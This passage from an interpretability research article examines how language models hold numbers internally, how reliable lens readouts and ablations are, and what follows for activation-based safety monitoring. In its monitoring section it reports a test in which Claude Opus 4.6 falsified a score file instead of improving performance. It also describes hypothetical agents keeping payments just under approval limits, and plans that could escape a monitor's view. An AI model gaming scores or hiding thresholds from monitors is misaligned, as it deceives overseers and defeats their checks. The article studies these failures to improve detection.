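In the experiment with 192 swaps, the overall rate was 40 per cent. With the same model and method, it would have been 53 per cent without the number words and 88 per cent with countries alone.

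Test sets can also lose their hardest problems. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the final version of Olmo-3 often failed to stop writing when it added six-digit numbers, so Dalton limited some analyses to four digits. The comparison of answers with and without written steps included only problems that the model finished both ways. This left 383 problems for the version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and 291 for the final version. The results therefore describe additions that the models could finish.

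This leaves several kinds of quantity with little or no evidence:

- **Long numbers.** Probes can read parts of them, but neither the lens comparison nor the swap benchmark includes them.
- **Carries.** Dalton could read them moderately well but could not reliably change them.
- **Running totals.** Silent character counting comes closest. On Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number matched the true line width between 14 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.
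- **Estimates.** A list with *forty*, 39 and 41 could mean that the model is unsure of the count, or that it knows the count and the lens is imprecise.
- **Probabilities.** A value such as 0.35 usually takes several tokens, and a model could favour one outcome without working out a figure at all.

As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-lens's top 25 at any point, counting all the workspace layers together, and only one or two were at a single layer. That experiment didn't use amounts, so it is unclear whether the J-space could hold several totals at once, such as the balances of ten accounts.

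### Word problems with and without written steps

The best evidence that the J-space matters for longer quantitative problems is an ablation on GSM8K. Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, across a band of layers. They used three strengths, which differed in how many layers the ablation covered. They exempted the ten most likely tokens in the model's normal output because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning, not its choice of the next word.

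GSM8K was one of fourteen tasks. Even the strongest ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summarization and decoding simple ciphers fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K, the model's score fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to give the answer directly.

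Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Results from DeepSeek V3 fit this interpretation. When Brauer and colleagues had that model write out its working for chains of equations, each intermediate value appeared in the logit lens just before the position where the model wrote it. Once a number is in the text, later positions can retrieve it. Dalton's models also relied on written numbers, since all three versions of Olmo-3 answered more accurately when given working written by the final version.

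However, the exemption for likely output tokens may account for some of the difference. If a model is about to write 21 as part of its working, 21 is probably among its ten most likely tokens, so the ablation doesn't remove it. The ablation can remove 21 when the model has to answer directly, because 21 is then an intermediate step that it doesn't write down. The two conditions therefore differ in which numbers the ablation can remove as well as in whether the model writes them down.

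The result also doesn't show that the lost information was numerical. Gurnee and colleagues tested a random-direction ablation on two-step questions and ordinary text, but they compared the GSM8K scores only with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Comparing an ablation that removes only number tokens with one of the same size that removes only other words would show which the direct answers depend on.

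A model that scores well when it writes out its steps may not have used the method those steps describe. Writing a number down can help a model use it later, even if the model's explanation of where the number came from is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly said it had carried the 1.

### What an empty readout is worth

If a reader doesn't find a number, the model may have computed it in a form the reader doesn't detect, or it may have reached its answer without computing that number. Liang and colleagues found that small looped transformers can use shortcuts in a task to give correct answers without consistently representing every intermediate state.

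One of their tasks shows how such a shortcut could arise. The model starts with a number $s_0$ and updates it with a series of multipliers:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

Suppose each step multiplies the current number by the next multiplier, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by $M$. If $M$ is 10, the starting number is 5 and the multipliers are 3, 7, 0 and 4, the steps give 6, 3, 1 and 5. Multiplying by 0 makes the third result 1 whatever came before, so a model could skip the first two steps and still answer 5. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model computed every value in the intended chain. This example is invented, and the models may have used other shortcuts.

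How much an empty readout says about whether the model computed a value depends on three quantities. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before looking, that the model computed the value. Let $s$ be the share of computed values that the reader finds, and $f$ the share of uncomputed values that it reports by mistake. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{computed} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

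As an illustration, assume even odds that the model computed the value ($\pi = 0.5$) and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. For $s$, take 35 and 85 per cent, the lowest and highest rates that Brauer and colleagues report without a judge. With the weaker reader, the probability after an empty readout is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.40$$

With the better reader it is about 0.13. The next table adds a reader that never finds this kind of number, and a case in which the model very probably computed the value:

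| Share of computed values found | Probability after an empty readout, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 35% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.58 |

An empty readout from the weaker reader barely changes the probability that the model computed the value. Even after an empty readout from the better reader, the model more likely than not computed it, if there was good reason to think so beforehand. If the starting odds are even, a hit is far more informative, raising the probability to about 95 per cent with the weaker reader and 98 per cent with the better one.

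Taking more readings helps only if they can fail independently. Ten independent empty readings from the weaker reader would reduce the probability that the model stores the number from 50 to below 2 per cent. But if the model stores the number in a format the reader can't detect, it will be missed at all ten positions, and the other nine readings add almost no evidence.

The share of computed answers that a reader finds can also change with the situation. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while silently solving an arithmetic problem. The answer reached the J-lens's top five in 95 per cent of trials, but in only 72 per cent when Claude also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits. If the model computed the answer in every trial and the other assumptions stay the same, the probability that it computed an answer despite an empty readout rises from about 5 to 22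 per cent. A reader's success rate on simple test prompts therefore can't be assumed to hold in a long conversation with several tasks.

### Thresholds, scores and counts in safety monitoring

Some harmful behaviour depends on a quantity. A model might change a test score, keep a payment just below the limit for human approval, or behave differently after a certain number of requests. A monitor could look for the plan, the number or both, but current lenses seem better suited to finding the plan.

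In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the J-lens listed *manipulation*. In the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, the lens listed *realistic*, which Gurnee and colleagues think reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. In the case of the rigged tool, *secret* appeared immediately after the wrong result, 492. Such words could prompt a reviewer to check the figures, even if the lens identifies none of them.

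Finding the relevant number would often not be enough to understand the reasoning, because a J-lens list shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues describe a list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, which doesn't show what the eight refers to. Similarly, if an agent may spend 500 dollars, a list containing 480 and 500 doesn't show which is the planned payment and which is the limit. A payment of 12,500 dollars would also usually span several tokens.

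A model may also apply a threshold without any number appearing in the lens. Claude already does this when it breaks lines at a fixed width. A rule about payments or requests could become equally routine if training rewarded it often enough.

Brauer and colleagues argue that monitoring should cover a model's activations as well as its text, because the activations can show what the model is computing even when the text is uninformative. Such monitoring could be needed even if nobody supplies filler. Given examples with filler and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to "cleanly decomposable tasks", which have intermediate values that researchers know in advance and can name.

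Gurnee and colleagues also recommend their lens for monitoring, because it takes little compute and could flag transcripts for review. But they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. Harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might run in a fixed circuit outside the J-space, and a plan's key concept might not have a single-token name.

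These positions are compatible. It isn't yet known how closely dangerous reasoning resembles the tasks on which readers work. A plan to get around a limit is probably unfamiliar and easy to describe in words, which makes it easier for the lens to read. The comparison with the limit may be harder to read because it may be routine and involve a long number. The falsified scores fit this pattern, but researchers chose that case because it was interesting, so it is weak evidence of how often a monitor would succeed. For now, a monitor can reasonably treat a suspicious word or number as a reason to investigate, but it can't treat the absence of a number as evidence that the model isn't using one.

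Assuming even odds is also unrealistic for rare behaviour. When an NLA-based pipeline searched about 94,000 positions in test transcripts for signs that Opus 4.6 silently recognised a test, it flagged 198, or 0.2 per cent. If a hidden threshold were equally rare and the false-alarm rate were still 2 per cent, only about 8 per cent of hits from the reader that finds 85 per cent of values would be correct, and about 3 per cent of hits from the weaker reader. Most empty readouts would be correct, mainly because hidden thresholds would be so rare.

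### Reporting results about numbers

The 192 swaps show why papers should report results for each type of content as well as an average. Papers should also separate numbers in the prompt from numbers the model has to calculate, and give their length in tokens. For the sum in the first table, swapping 17 had almost no effect but swapping 21 changed the answer, a difference that a single score for numbers would hide.

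A paper that reports an empty readout also needs a positive control with numbers. This means testing the same reader on known quantities of the same kind, in similar prompts, where the model must have computed them. Finding a word such as *spider* does not show that the reader can find numbers. The control has to be fairly large for an empty readout to be good evidence that the model did not compute a value. If the starting odds that it did are even and the reader's false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, an empty readout lowers that probability to 5 per cent only if the reader finds about 95 per cent of computed values. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would have to test about 57 known values without a miss.

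Interventions also need a positive control, and Gurnee and colleagues used a suitable one on Opus 4.5. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21 and over many with a different first sum, then added the difference between the averages to the activation at one layer. This edit changed the answer when applied around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), but not at earlier or later layers. If a lens swap fails at a layer where this edit works, the failure can't be due to the choice of layer.

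Researchers should report separately how well a quantity can be read from a model and how well it can be controlled, because one can be high while the other is low. In tests of DeepSeek V3 on equations, the intermediate value was among the two highest-ranked number tokens in 82 per cent of cases, but transplanting the whole filler produced the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent. Researchers should also state what the edit changed and whether success meant any change in the answer or exactly the predicted one.

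Comparisons between numbers and words should use edits of the same size, because a standard swap disadvantages words with a low workspace loading. Gurnee and colleagues matched the control edits to the J-space ablation in size at every layer and token position in their experiments on Claude's descriptions of experience. Researchers could likewise match the size of a swap from *seven* to *eight* with that of a swap from *France* to *China*, and report the size of each edit relative to the activation. They should also include a random edit of that size, since a large enough disturbance can change an answer without changing the number the model is using.
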